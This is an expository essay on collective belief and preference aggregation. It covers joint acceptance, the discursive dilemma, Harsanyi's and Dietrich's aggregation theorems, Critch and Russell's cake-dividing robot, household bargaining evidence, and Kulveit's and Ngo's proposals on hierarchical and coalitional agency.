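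Mohammad Shokri proposes that a group believes something if enough of its members believe it given the considerations that count for the group, and also believe that most of the others do too. On a jury, for example, each juror can believe that the defendant is innocent given the admissible evidence, while privately thinking that he did it.

Margaret Gilbert's *Modelling collective belief* (1987) argues that a non-summative account fits our everyday understanding of group belief better than a summative one. On her account, which applies her idea of joint commitment to the case of belief, a group believes something when its members have openly expressed their willingness to accept it together, and this is common knowledge among them. One of her examples, which Kocourek describes, is a poetry club whose members try at the end of each meeting to agree on an assessment of the poem they have read.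 If they agree that the poem is moving, then the club believes it is moving, even if a member who went along with this privately finds it sentimental.

The most serious objection to this account is that it lets groups choose their beliefs too easily. Jennifer Lackey, in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), imagines that the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all know that smoking is dangerous, but jointly accept that it is safe. If joint acceptance is belief, the company now believes that smoking is safe, so it isn't lying when it says so. A defender can answer that the directors have only agreed to say that smoking is safe. If they still treat it as dangerous when they plan, for example by setting money aside for lawsuits, then they have jointly accepted that it is dangerous, and their public statement is a lie. This answer doesn't help if they treat smoking as safe in everything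 they do together.

Other critics argue that Gilbert is describing acceptance, not belief, because a group can accept a claim simply to serve its goals. In *Belief and acceptance as features of groups*, Gilbert disputes the charges that collective beliefs don't aim at truth and that they have the wrong relation to the will. She argues that the term "collective acceptance" would be better used for something else. *What Really Divides Gilbert and the Rejectionists?* examines her arguments and argues that the critics' view is still viable.

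Many predictions don't depend on whether we call a union's accepted position a belief, since the union will argue from it in the talks either way. The distinction matters more when the union gets new evidence. If the firm opens its books and they show that it can't pay, a union that believed the firm could pay should change its mind, while one that adopted the claim as a bargaining position may stick to it.

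Lackey also thinks that joint acceptance depends too much on circumstances. Suppose a committee must name the likely winner of a horse race before the gates open. Most members rank Cisco first and Whiskey last, the others rank Whiskey first and Cisco last, and everyone ranks Jasper second. They have no time to argue, so they agree on Jasper, though nobody thinks Jasper is the most likely winner. With another hour, the majority would have persuaded the rest to choose Cisco. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), an essay responding to her book, replies that individuals also reach different beliefs when rushed.

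### Three judges

A group that counts its members' honest opinions on every question, instead of choosing its beliefs, faces a different problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with a court of three judges. The defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q).

| | p: valid contract | q: he broke it | p and q: liable |
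|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court takes a majority vote on all three questions, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable for breaking it. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The court can instead vote only on the first two questions and derive the conclusion, which makes him liable, or vote only on the conclusion, which doesn't.

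The two procedures can give different results even when all the members agree on the conclusion. In another of their examples, three workers who own their firm are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support the purchase only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the purchase. But every claim has a two-to-one majority, so if they vote on the claims and accept the conclusion that follows, they will buy the device.

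Groups can also run into the problem over several months. A party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, then have to decide in September whether to cut spending on everything else. A different majority may form each time, and the three decisions may be inconsistent.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that changing the voting rule won't remove the problem in general. They consider groups of at least two people who judge at least p, q, "p and q" and "not both p and q". They assume that each person's judgments are complete (she accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts). They then set three conditions on the rule that turns members' judgments into the group's:

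- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that meets all three conditions always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

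The example of the three judges shows why. Anonymity and systematicity require a group to treat two propositions alike if the same number of members accept each. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q", so the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", and therefore p, which it has rejected. The same tie can arise in larger groups with an odd number of members. In a group with an even number, half can accept "p and q" and the other half its negation, so the rule must again treat the two alike.

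Some critics objected to systematicity because one might well want to treat premises and conclusions differently. In *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) replaced systematicity with unbiasedness and still proved an impossibility result.

An observer who infers a group's beliefs from its members' beliefs is applying a rule of this kind. The manager might survey the judges, count their answers and ascribe to the court a contradictory set of beliefs, which wouldn't help her predict its ruling. Despite the theorem, counting works well for the views that many actual groups hold. But even if she knows what every judge thinks, she may be unable to predict the ruling unless she also knows how the court decides.

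List and Pettit describe several ways in which groups escape the dilemma by giving something up, and what the observer needs to find out is different for each:

- Some groups give up anonymity and let one person, or a small board, settle the group's view. The observer should study those people.
- Some give up systematicity by voting on premises and deriving the rest. The observer needs to know what members think of the premises, and which questions the group treats as premises.
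- Some give up completeness by requiring a large majority. For three questions, any majority of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency, but our judges never reach it, so on this rule the court would have no view about anything.
- In some groups, members' opinions line up from left to right, so that on every question the supporters are all on one side of the opponents. This gives up universal domain. Majority voting is then safe if the number of members is odd, and the result matches the views of the person in the middle.

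### Lackey's alternative

Lackey also counts the view that groups form beliefs by voting on premises as a non-summative account, because such a group can believe something that none of its members believes. She objects to it with another example of a tobacco company. Its three directors agree that smoking is safe only if it causes neither lung cancer, nor emphysema, nor heart disease. Each director thinks smoking causes a different one of these diseases and not the other two. All three therefore believe that smoking is dangerous, but for each disease, two of them vote that smoking doesn't cause it. On this account, the company then believes that smoking is safe, but Lackey says it would be lying if it announced this.

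She argues that a group could also pick whichever voting rule gives the answer it wants. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book, *The Epistemology of Groups*, replies that a group's charter can fix the rule in advance, so that the rule and the members' honest opinions determine what the group believes. This answers the objection about choice, but it is still odd to say that three directors who all think smoking is dangerous are sincere when they tell the public it is safe. Yes-or-no votes also leave out how sure each member is, which matters to anyone pooling probabilities.

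On Lackey's own account, a group believes something if a significant percentage of its "operative" members (those with a say in the matter, such as a company's directors) believe it, and if their reasons, taken together, are not substantively incoherent. To illustrate the condition on reasons, the review describes a department that unanimously prefers one job candidate. Half the members want the department to thrive and think she is the best researcher and teacher. The other half want to ruin it and think she is the worst. Strong evidence that she is an excellent researcher would make the first half favor her more and the second half favor her less. An observer who knew only that the department thinks she is the best candidate couldn't predict this.

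The review argues that members' reasons can cause the same trouble even when they don't conflict. Some of a government's security advisers might think a country is stable because its economy is sound, and others because its politics are calm. If the economy then collapses, we can't say what the group as a whole should conclude.

*Believing is said of groups in many ways* argues that Lackey's account of group belief fails her own test about lying. Eleven tobacco directors all believe that smoking causes cancer. Six correctly remember that tobacco contains chemical A, which causes cancer in one kind of tissue, and that it doesn't contain chemical B. The other five think it contains B and not A. Because their reasons contradict each other, Lackey's definition implies that the board doesn't believe smoking causes cancer, and so isn't lying when it denies that smoking does.

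*The Group Agent Account and the Pluralistic Ignorance Problem* (2025) criticizes the summative part of Lackey's account. In pluralistic ignorance, people privately believe one thing, think everyone else believes the opposite, and speak and act as if they agreed with everyone else. In the paper's example, each director on a board secretly distrusts science and thinks smoking is safe because people have done it for years. In meetings, the directors all weigh the evidence properly and tell each other that smoking is dangerous. They then agree to deny this in public and to keep their discussions secret. On Lackey's account, the board believes that smoking is safe, but its secrecy makes sense only if it believes that smoking is dangerous.

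One could defend Lackey by saying that the board is mistaken about its own belief, as people sometimes are. But an observer who wants to predict what the board will do next would do better to ascribe to it the belief the directors express in meetings. Their private beliefs would help her judge how long the board will keep acting on that belief, since one frank conversation might change its position.

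*Believing is said of groups in many ways* concludes that no single account is right, because we ascribe beliefs to groups for different purposes. A university may pay women less and promote them less often, though few people in it think that women's work is worth less. To explain this behaviour, we may reasonably ascribe that belief to the university anyway, and look for the source in its rules and habits. The essay also points out that a group's name can refer to different people in different sentences. "Russia believed that Rasputin was dishonest" is about Russians in general, but "Russia expected milder terms from Germany" may be about the government. In the Portland strike, "the union" can mean the negotiators who made the deal or the members who rejected it.

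### How people ascribe beliefs to groups

Gilbert's argument depends partly on what people ordinarily mean when they say a group believes something, which psychologists can test. In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) gave 116 Yale students and faculty eight short stories each.

In four of the stories, every member had an attitude that the group might lack. In one, the members of an organisation fighting the death penalty also set up a historical society with exactly the same membership, and the question is whether the historical society wants to fight the death penalty. In the other four stories, the group might have a mental state that no member had. For example, some members of a community association want punk at an event and hate classical music, while others want classical and hate punk,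 so the association settles on classic rock. The question is whether the association prefers classic rock.

Participants answered such questions on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). One set was asked about the group, another about "any" of its members and a third about "each" of them. In stories like the one about the historical society, people were less willing to attribute the attitude to the group than to its members. In stories like the one about the community association, they were more willing to attribute it to the group, and their average answer about the group was clearly above the middle of the scale. The wording of the question accounted for 42% of the variation in answers to the first kind of story and 62% for the second.

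These answers count against the simple summative account as a description of how people talk, since people denied the group an attitude that all its members had. They fit Gilbert's account better. But "the association prefers classic rock" may just report what the association chose. In another story, an organisation can build a space shuttle though no single member can, and participants may have been thinking of an ability more than a state of mind. The experiment also doesn't show whether groups really have the attitudes that people ascribe to them.

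Jenkins and colleagues then scanned the brains of 19 people to test whether people think about groups the way they think about individuals. Participants read 180 statements. A third described a person's state of mind ("George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was going down"), a third described a company's ("United Food Corp. was sure...") and a third didn't involve a mind. The researchers looked at three areas that are active when people think about other people's minds: the medial prefrontal cortex, the right temporo-parietal junction and the precuneus. All three were more active for statements about persons and companies than for those that didn't involve a mind. None showed a significant difference between persons and companies (p = 0.5, 0.93 and 0.15, respectively).

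The same brain areas were about equally active for persons and companies when participants predicted behaviour without reading any words for mental states. For example, participants had to say whether Hailwood (or, in the company version, United Food Corp.) would recall contaminated asparagus or cover up the problem.

With so few participants, the scans could easily have missed a small difference. Jenkins and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have been picturing individual employees as they read about the company. The researchers tried to prevent this by not mentioning or showing employees, but couldn't rule it out. The results therefore suggest that people use theory of mind to understand companies, but don't show that they picture a company as a single mind.

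### Thinking as "we"

The participants in the scanner had no connection to United Food Corp., but people also ascribe mental states to groups they belong to, as when Ana thinks "we know the walkout is on Friday". *Theory of collective mind* (Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues, 2023) uses its title as the name for the ability to ascribe a single mental state to a group that includes oneself.

They think people need it because common knowledge is otherwise hard to reach. An earlier paper, *Shared Worlds and Shared Minds* (Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of two colleagues stuck in a meeting before a planned picnic. It starts to rain, and one of them smiles. If he means it as consolation, the other will understand only if she knows that he knows that she has seen the rain. Each further "knows that" is harder to keep in mind, and no number of them is quite enough for common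 knowledge. The thought "We can see that it's raining" avoids the series because it contains only one point of view.

The 2023 paper distinguishes awareness of the world ("we are aware of this tree") from awareness of the group's own state of mind ("we are aware that we like this tree"). The first should help people cooperate when cooperation benefits each of them. The second should also help when cooperating is risky for the individual.

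To support the first claim, Shteynberg and colleagues cite an experiment based on the Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. When players learned the payoffs privately, about one in five cooperated. When the experimenters announced the payoffs publicly, more than four in five did. Other players knew that their partner knew the payoffs, and some of them also knew that their partner knew that they knew. They still cooperated significantly less than players who heard the public announcement.

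For the second, they cite a study using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Pairs of players had the same reaction to an inkblot, either at the same moment or ten seconds apart. Those who reacted ten seconds apart cooperated considerably less.

Both experiments show that cooperation depends on how people come to share information, and not only on what each of them knows. They are weaker evidence that the players imagined a collective mind. In the Stag Hunt, a player who hears a public announcement can cooperate just because they expect the other player to. The inkblot result is harder to explain this way, because players earn more by defecting even when their partner cooperates. But the shared feeling may just have made the players like each other. Shteynberg and colleagues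 mention more direct evidence from social media, where people discussing a television show used "we" and "us" more during the live broadcast and "I" and "me" more afterwards. They leave open how best to measure and manipulate representations of a collective mind.

Ascribing a mind to one's own group also serves a different purpose from ascribing one to another group. When the manager thinks "they know the walkout is on Friday", she is predicting how people with a different point of view will behave. When Ana thinks "we know it", she is treating her own point of view and the others' as the same, which gives her the confidence to walk out. If Ben and Carla think so too, they will all walk out together. Shteynberg and colleagues leave open how their theory would change for a "them", and whether thinking as "we" uses the same mental processes as thinking about one other person. The scans of people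 reading about United Food Corp. can't settle the second question, because none of those people was part of the company.

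## When one set of beliefs and goals can describe a coalition

Ana can think "we know the walkout is on Friday" because she, Ben and Carla agree about the date. But they may disagree about their goals and much else that matters to the union. Economists have worked out when a single goal and a single set of probabilities can still represent all the members, which depends mainly on whether they disagree about the facts.

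### Members who share their beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi proved the basic result in 1955. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla each maximise expected utility and agree on all the probabilities. Suppose also that the union maximises expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever all three members are. Then the union's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, give or take a constant that never affects a choice:

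U = w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B + w_C × u_C.

Suppose a pay deal is worth 10 to Ana, 8 to Ben and 1 to Carla, and a deal on hours is worth 2, 4 and 9 to them. With equal weights, the union prefers the pay deal, by 19 to 15. If Carla's weight is double the others', it prefers the deal on hours, by 24 to 20.

The proof starts from the requirement that the union be indifferent between options that give every member the same expected utility. Its value for an option can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two deals, each member's expected utility is halfway between her values for the two deals. The union also maximises expected utility, so its value is halfway between its own values for them. With a biased coin, the members' values and the union's are all averaged using the coin's probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities,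 plus a constant, satisfies this for every coin.

So far a weight could be zero or negative. To make all the weights positive, we also have to require that the union prefers a deal whenever at least one member prefers it and nobody is against it.

The weights stay the same from one decision to the next, so once the manager has estimated them from past disputes, she can treat the union as one agent with one goal. Harsanyi also took his theorem to support utilitarianism. Critics dispute this because the numbers that describe a person's choices between gambles may not measure how well that person's life goes. The manager can ignore that argument because she only wants to predict choices.

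But a union that votes on one issue at a time may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Suppose it holds three votes, and in each one two members gain 1 from the winning option while the third loses 10, with a different member losing each time. In total, each member gains 2 and loses 10. All three would have preferred the reverse of all three results, so the union has gone against a unanimous preference, and no fixed set of positive weights can account for its choices.

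### A duel

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows what differing beliefs do by adapting a story from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. Two gentlemen, here called Arthur and Basil, have quarrelled and must decide whether to fight. Each values winning at 1 and not fighting at 0. Arthur is afraid of dying and values losing at −5, while Basil is reckless and values losing at 0. Arthur will win if he is stronger. Basil will win if he is stronger, or if they are equally strong and he has the better weapon. Each man is confident:

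| | Arthur is stronger | Basil is stronger | Basil has the better weapon | Expected utility of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Basil | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| The pair, by averaging | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |

Both men want to fight, since both expected utilities are above zero. The last row describes an imaginary agent whose utilities and probabilities are the averages of theirs. It values a win for Arthur at (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and a win for Basil at (−5 + 1)/2 = −2, and it thinks each result is equally likely. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.75, so it would refuse the duel that both men want.

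Multiplying out the averages shows where the −0.75 comes from. It is a quarter of the sum of four terms. Two are the men's own expected utilities, 0.10 and 0.85. The other two combine one man's beliefs with the other's values. Basil's values with Arthur's beliefs give 0.15. Arthur's values with Basil's beliefs give −4.10, because a man who dreads death and is 85% sure he will lose has good reason to stay at home. This term alone makes the result negative, although nobody in the story combines those beliefs and values.

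Using a different average would not solve the general problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that combine beliefs and values separately, as the averaging rule does. Such a group must sometimes override a unanimous preference unless one member dictates. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, allowed the group to combine them in any way and reached a similar result. If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility and its probability must each be a weighted sum of the members'. When the members' utilities or probabilities are independent (roughly, no member's are a mixture of the others'), some member is then a kind of dictator. Under a stronger unanimity condition, the same independence makes a group agent impossible unless the members have identical beliefs or identical values.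 Mongin found exceptions only where the independence fails.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

One solution is to deny that a group should always respect unanimity. Arthur and Basil agree to fight only because each thinks he will win, and they can't both be right. Mongin later called such agreement spurious. Dietrich gives a political example in which all the citizens of a country want it to leave a larger union. Some want the country to be open to the world, others want it to be isolated, and each group thinks leaving will bring about what it wants.

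Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group should respect unanimity only when the choice depends on events to which all the members give the same probability. This weaker condition makes a group agent possible, and that agent has to use weighted averages of the members' utilities and of their probabilities.

Dietrich thinks this still lets in some spurious agreement. Suppose everyone believes that Brexit will harm the British economy and therefore wants Britain to stay in the EU. Some expect harm because they think the government's advisers predicted it and were telling the truth. The rest think the advisers predicted no harm and were mistaken. The members therefore share a belief about the harm for incompatible reasons. He would require a group to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probability of every event in the model.

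Others would go back to respecting unanimity everywhere. To infer someone's beliefs from her choices, we must assume that she values an outcome equally whatever else is true, and her choices can't confirm this. A strict behaviourist can therefore conclude that "spurious agreement" has no clear meaning.

A group may also act on a spurious agreement even if it ought not to. Arthur and Basil can still meet at dawn, and an observer who modelled them as the averaged agent would wrongly predict that they stay at home. The averaged agent suits a pair who have handed the decision to somebody else, such as a friend who knows what both men think and is responsible for both of them.

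### What happens when the group learns something

The averaged agent also fails to update by Bayes' rule when everyone learns that Basil doesn't have the better weapon. Arthur and Basil each apply the rule, so Arthur's probability that he is stronger rises to 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.94, and Basil's probability that Arthur is stronger rises to 0.15/0.30 = 0.50. Averaging these gives the pair a probability of 0.72 and an expected utility of −0.19, so it still refuses to fight. If the pair had instead updated its own earlier probabilities, its probability would be 0.50/0.60 ≈ 0.83 and its expected utility about 0.08, so it would now want the duel.

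An outsider could exploit the difference. Suppose a duel will take place only if Basil turns out not to have the better weapon. Before the news, the duel's expected utility for the pair is 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.10 × (−2) = 0.05, so the pair would pay 0.04 to arrange it. If the pair then learns that he doesn't have the better weapon, the duel is worth −0.19, and the pair would pay 0.15 to call it off. The pair therefore loses 0.04 if he has the weapon and 0.19 if he doesn't, and no duel takes place in either case. A group like this can't keep to a plan, and people can also steer its decisions by choosing when to release information.

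The news changes how much each man's opinion counts in the average. Arthur already thought Basil probably had no better weapon, so the probabilities he gives the two remaining possibilities hardly grow. Basil had put only 0.30 on those two possibilities, so his probabilities more than triple. Both before and after the news, Arthur puts the odds that he is the stronger man at 17 to 1, and Basil puts them at even. The averaged agent's odds fall from 5 to 1 to 2.6 to 1, although neither man has changed his mind about who is stronger.

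Dietrich solves this by taking the square root of the product of the two men's probabilities for each possibility, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The possibility that Arthur is stronger gets √(0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 0.357, and the other two get 0.087 and 0.265. After rescaling, the pair's probabilities are 0.504, 0.122 and 0.374. The odds that Arthur is the stronger man are now √(17 × 1) ≈ 4.1 to 1. They don't depend on how much probability either man gave to the better weapon, so they stay the same when the news rules it out.

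| Expected utility of fighting, for the pair | Before the news | After the news | What Bayes' rule requires after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the probabilities | −0.75 | −0.19 | 0.08 |
| Multiplying the probabilities | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

His theorem is that this is essentially the only solution. He puts three conditions on the rule that turns members' preferences into the group's, besides requiring that the group maximise expected utility:

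- When everyone learns something, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
- When the members agree on all probabilities and are all indifferent between two options, so is the group.
- Small changes in the members' preferences don't cause jumps in the group's.

A rule meets all three conditions if and only if the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probability for each state is proportional to

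p_1^v_1 × p_2^v_2 × … × p_n^v_n,

where the exponents v measure how much each member's opinion counts, are never negative and add up to 1. The square roots in the duel are the case where both exponents are a half. The theorem needs at least one possible state that no member rules out, and it curiously fails when there are exactly two states. Harsanyi's theorem is the special case with one state, in which there is nothing to disagree about.

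A rational group agent is therefore possible even when its members disagree about both facts and values. But it still overrules Arthur and Basil before the news, when both want to fight. And if even one member whose exponent is above zero gives a state zero probability, the product is zero, so the group rules that state out too.

Another problem with multiplication is that the group's beliefs can depend on how finely we divide up the possibilities. If we merge Basil's two ways of winning into one, each man is 85% sure that he will win, and the pair's probability that Arthur wins drops from 0.504 to exactly 0.5. Averages don't have this problem. Dietrich answers that real people also change their probabilities when they start to distinguish more possibilities, so even an average of real people's beliefs would shift.

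### A bet on a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, take the opposite approach to Dietrich's by keeping unanimity and giving up the single belief. In their example, another Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

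If they tell the robot to cut the cake in half, each gets 20. They could also tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this bet by her own beliefs, and Bob expects the same by his, so both prefer it to an even split.

No robot with a fixed goal will carry it out. Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus 1 − r times Bob's. Giving Alice everything is worth 30r, cutting the cake in half is worth 20, and giving Bob everything is worth 30(1 − r). These values don't depend on the colour, so the robot always gives Bob the cake if r is below 1/3, splits it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice if r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving Bob everything, so it could let the colour decide, but Alice would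 still never get more than half. Likewise, Bob would never get more than half at 2/3. Whatever r is, at least one of them expects 20 or less.

Their bet is a spurious agreement in Mongin's sense. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces a total of 30 and sharing produces 40. A friend of both who had no opinion about the colour would tell them to share.

### Weights that shift

To find out what the robot should do in general, Critch and Russell consider the moment when Alice and Bob choose its instructions. A set of instructions is Pareto-optimal, by each party's own beliefs, if and only if it maximises

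w_A × E_A + w_B × E_B

for some weights w_A and w_B, where E_A is the utility Alice expects by her own beliefs and E_B is the utility Bob expects by his. (They can also let a coin choose between two sets of instructions. The achievable pairs of expected utilities therefore form a shape without dents, and every point on its outer edge is the best one for some choice of weights.)

Alice's expectation is a sum over everything that the robot might observe. Each observation contributes the probability she gives it times the utility she would then expect. Bob's works in the same way. The instructions can name a different action for each observation, so we can maximise the sum one observation at a time. After observing o, the robot should choose the action a that maximises

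w_A × P_A(o) × E_A(a, o) + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B(a, o).

Each owner's weight is now their original weight times the probability they gave to what happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice has 90% of the total weight after a red cake. This is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If they had been only 60% sure, she would have had 60% of the weight after a red cake, and they would have shared it. Sharing would have been right because a bet would then have been worth only 18 to each of them.

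The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with "Alice is right" and "Bob is right" as the hypotheses. Even when the evidence favors one of them, the robot still uses Alice's beliefs, updated on what it has seen, to judge what is good for Alice, and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's theorem. Arthur and Basil would fight under this rule both before and after the news, because each man's own expected utility is positive both times.

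The weights keep changing as more evidence comes in. Suppose two parties form a government for five years. The Blues think each year has a 60% chance of strong growth, and the Greens think the chance is 40%. They start with equal weights and agree to act on this rule. After five years of strong growth, the Blues' weight is (0.6/0.4)⁵ ≈ 7.6 times the Greens', and the government does nearly everything the Blues want.

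Each party still wants what it always wanted, and neither has broken the agreement. An observer who assumes that a coalition has a fixed goal would misread the situation, probably concluding that the Blues had outmanoeuvred their partners or that the Greens had adopted the Blues' values.

He would do badly with the cakes too. When Alice gets the whole of a red cake, he infers that the robot cares mostly about her and expects her to get the next one. But suppose the second cake is green. Alice gave red followed by green a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and Bob gave it 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the weights are equal again and the robot cuts the second cake in half. This assumes that both owners think the colours are independent and that the values of the two cakes add up. An observer who had inferred the rule "red for Alice, green for Bob" would also be wrong, because he would expect Bob to get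 the whole green cake. To predict the robot, an observer needs to know what each owner expected and everything the robot has seen.

Critch and Russell describe what an ideal agreement would do, but they don't show that real coalitions behave this way. They assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, have taken them into account and still disagree. In practice, Alice might wonder what Bob knows about the cake that makes him so sure. They also assume that the owners can't interfere later. Bob is happy with the bet before he sees the cake, but if it turns out to be red, he gains by breaking the deal. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to honour them.

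### Households

Economists have tested the fixed-goal model most directly on families. Traditional models treat a household as if it maximised one utility function, either because its members have reached a consensus or because one of them dominates. This unitary model predicts that, because the family pools its money to serve one goal, it will buy the same things whether the husband or the wife receives a given £10. It also implies that a government that pays a benefit to mothers instead of fathers will not help children any more by doing so.

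A wife with high earnings may differ from other wives in many ways, so a simple comparison of families could mislead. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales instead studied a British policy change in the late 1970s that moved a substantial child allowance from fathers to mothers. Spending on women's and children's clothing then rose relative to spending on men's clothing, contrary to the unitary model's prediction.

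The reform also replaced a tax credit with a direct payment, so families may have reacted to how the money arrived as well as to who received it. Later research on the same reform looked at individual households and a wide range of goods, and again found that mothers and children had gained at fathers' expense. Married couples without children showed no similar shift, so it is unlikely that women's spending was rising everywhere. But this comparison can't separate the effect of who received the money from the effect of how it arrived, because neither change affected couples without children.

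*Separate-Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market* offers a possible explanation of why the recipient matters. In its model, a couple bargain over how to use their money, and the outcome depends on their threat point, which is what each would have if they stopped cooperating. A mother who receives the allowance herself would still control it then, so she can hold out for more while they cooperate. Other economists assume only that the couple's agreement is Pareto-optimal. In terms of Harsanyi's formula, the household still maximises a weighted sum, but the weights can depend on who brings in the money.

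Later tests give a more mixed picture. In *The Effect of Gender-Targeted Transfers*, Almås, Somville and Vandewalle randomly assigned weekly payments in Indian households to either a man or a woman, and tracked the money using detailed financial diaries. They found little sign that the recipient's sex changed what the household consumed, but women who received the payments gained power. The unitary model would have predicted these households' consumption fairly well, even though it cannot represent the change in who made the decisions. Perhaps the men and women wanted much the same things, so a shift in power between them had little effect on what the household consumed.

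*Gender-targeted transfers by default?* (Lindahl, Rosenqvist and Selin, 2023) compared two defaults for Sweden's child allowance, one that paid it all to the mother and one that split it equally between the parents. The default had a huge and lasting effect on whose account the money went into. The study found no indication that mothers who received all of it worked less or took on more of the childcare. But this is weaker evidence for the unitary model than the Indian experiment, because work and childcare may not respond to money the way spending does. Some of the parents had also separated, so they weren't one household.

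Even a household that passes the test may not have a single goal. Suppose a husband and wife don't cooperate, but each spends some of their own money on the children. If £10 of income moves from him to her, she can contribute £10 more and he can contribute £10 less, so the family buys the same things as before. An observer would wrongly infer that the couple had a shared goal, and could detect the mistake only if the transfer were so large that one of them stopped contributing.

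### Agents made of agents

The theorems about duels and cakes take the members as given and show what the group could be like. Some AI safety researchers want a theory that covers both levels at once. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a published conversation with the AI model Claude, Jan Kulveit considers systems where it helps to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, such as companies and their departments. He counts something as an agent if Dennett's intentional stance predicts it well. By this standard a university's tea appreciation society can be an agent, though a weak one.

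He has three requirements for such a theory:

1. The whole and its parts must be the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and the outcome is a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
2. The theory must be able to describe real situations. These include conflicts between levels, a whole that gains agency at its members' expense, and a company that tries to make its employees more loyal.
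3. The objects must have something like beliefs and goals.

Dietrich's group agent meets the first and third requirements, since the members and the group all maximise expected utility. It doesn't meet the second, because its beliefs and goals are just a formula applied to those of its members, so it can't have intentions toward them. Kulveit thinks no existing theory meets all three. He hopes for a breakthrough like the invention of game theory, and would like a way to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

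Several readers doubted that one theory could fit every level. One pointed out that the physical laws that describe large systems often look nothing like those that govern their parts. Another thought that a single human mind is poorly described as a collection of agents. A similar objection, based on evolution, is that the parts of a body survive or die together, whereas the members of a community can prosper at each other's expense, so we should expect much more conflict within a community than within a body.

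Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a more specific proposal called coalitional agency. He starts from a weakness in Harsanyi's formula. Suppose Alice and Bob value cake in strict proportion to its size. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will give all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and the smallest bribe can sway it. It can never strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes, so it can't value fairness between Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob also have to report their utilities, and each can gain by lying.

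Ngo therefore suggests thinking of a coalition as a procedure that its members do best by following honestly. Examples include "I cut, you choose", voting, and letting each member make all the decisions of a certain kind. Members can't foresee every choice they will face, so they would bargain over which procedure to use rather than over each outcome.

A procedure has no obvious beliefs or goals, so Ngo builds it from parts that can play those roles. The members bet on a prediction market, and its prices serve as the coalition's beliefs. They bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and they vote on what the coalition should value. Members who predict well grow richer and have more influence on later prices, much as Alice's weight grows when the cake is red. Ngo conjectures that agents who bargain over procedures would often end up with something like this, but he has not proved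 the conjecture and calls the work vague and tentative.

Most replies to Ngo debated whether the weighted sum is as bad as he thinks. One critic argued that two AI systems that merge would want a Pareto-optimal arrangement, since otherwise both could do better. Pareto-optimal arrangements maximise a weighted sum, sometimes after a coin toss to decide which. Ngo replied that such an arrangement may require one party to hold all the power and promise to look after the other. In a marriage, the most consistent plan might be for one spouse to make every decision with both people's interests in mind, but few people would trust a partner that far. Democracies likewise accept a lot of waste to avoid giving anyone that much power.

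Another critic denied that strict proportionality is a problem. If Alice and Bob don't yet know which of them will be cheaper to supply with cake, both can expect more cake from a rule that gives it all to the cheaper one. If they value a second slice less than the first, as in Critch and Russell's example, equal weights lead them to share. Ngo accepted this for ideal bargainers, but pointed out that both would have a reason to lie about how much their cake costs, and that whoever learned they would get no more cake would have a reason to leave.

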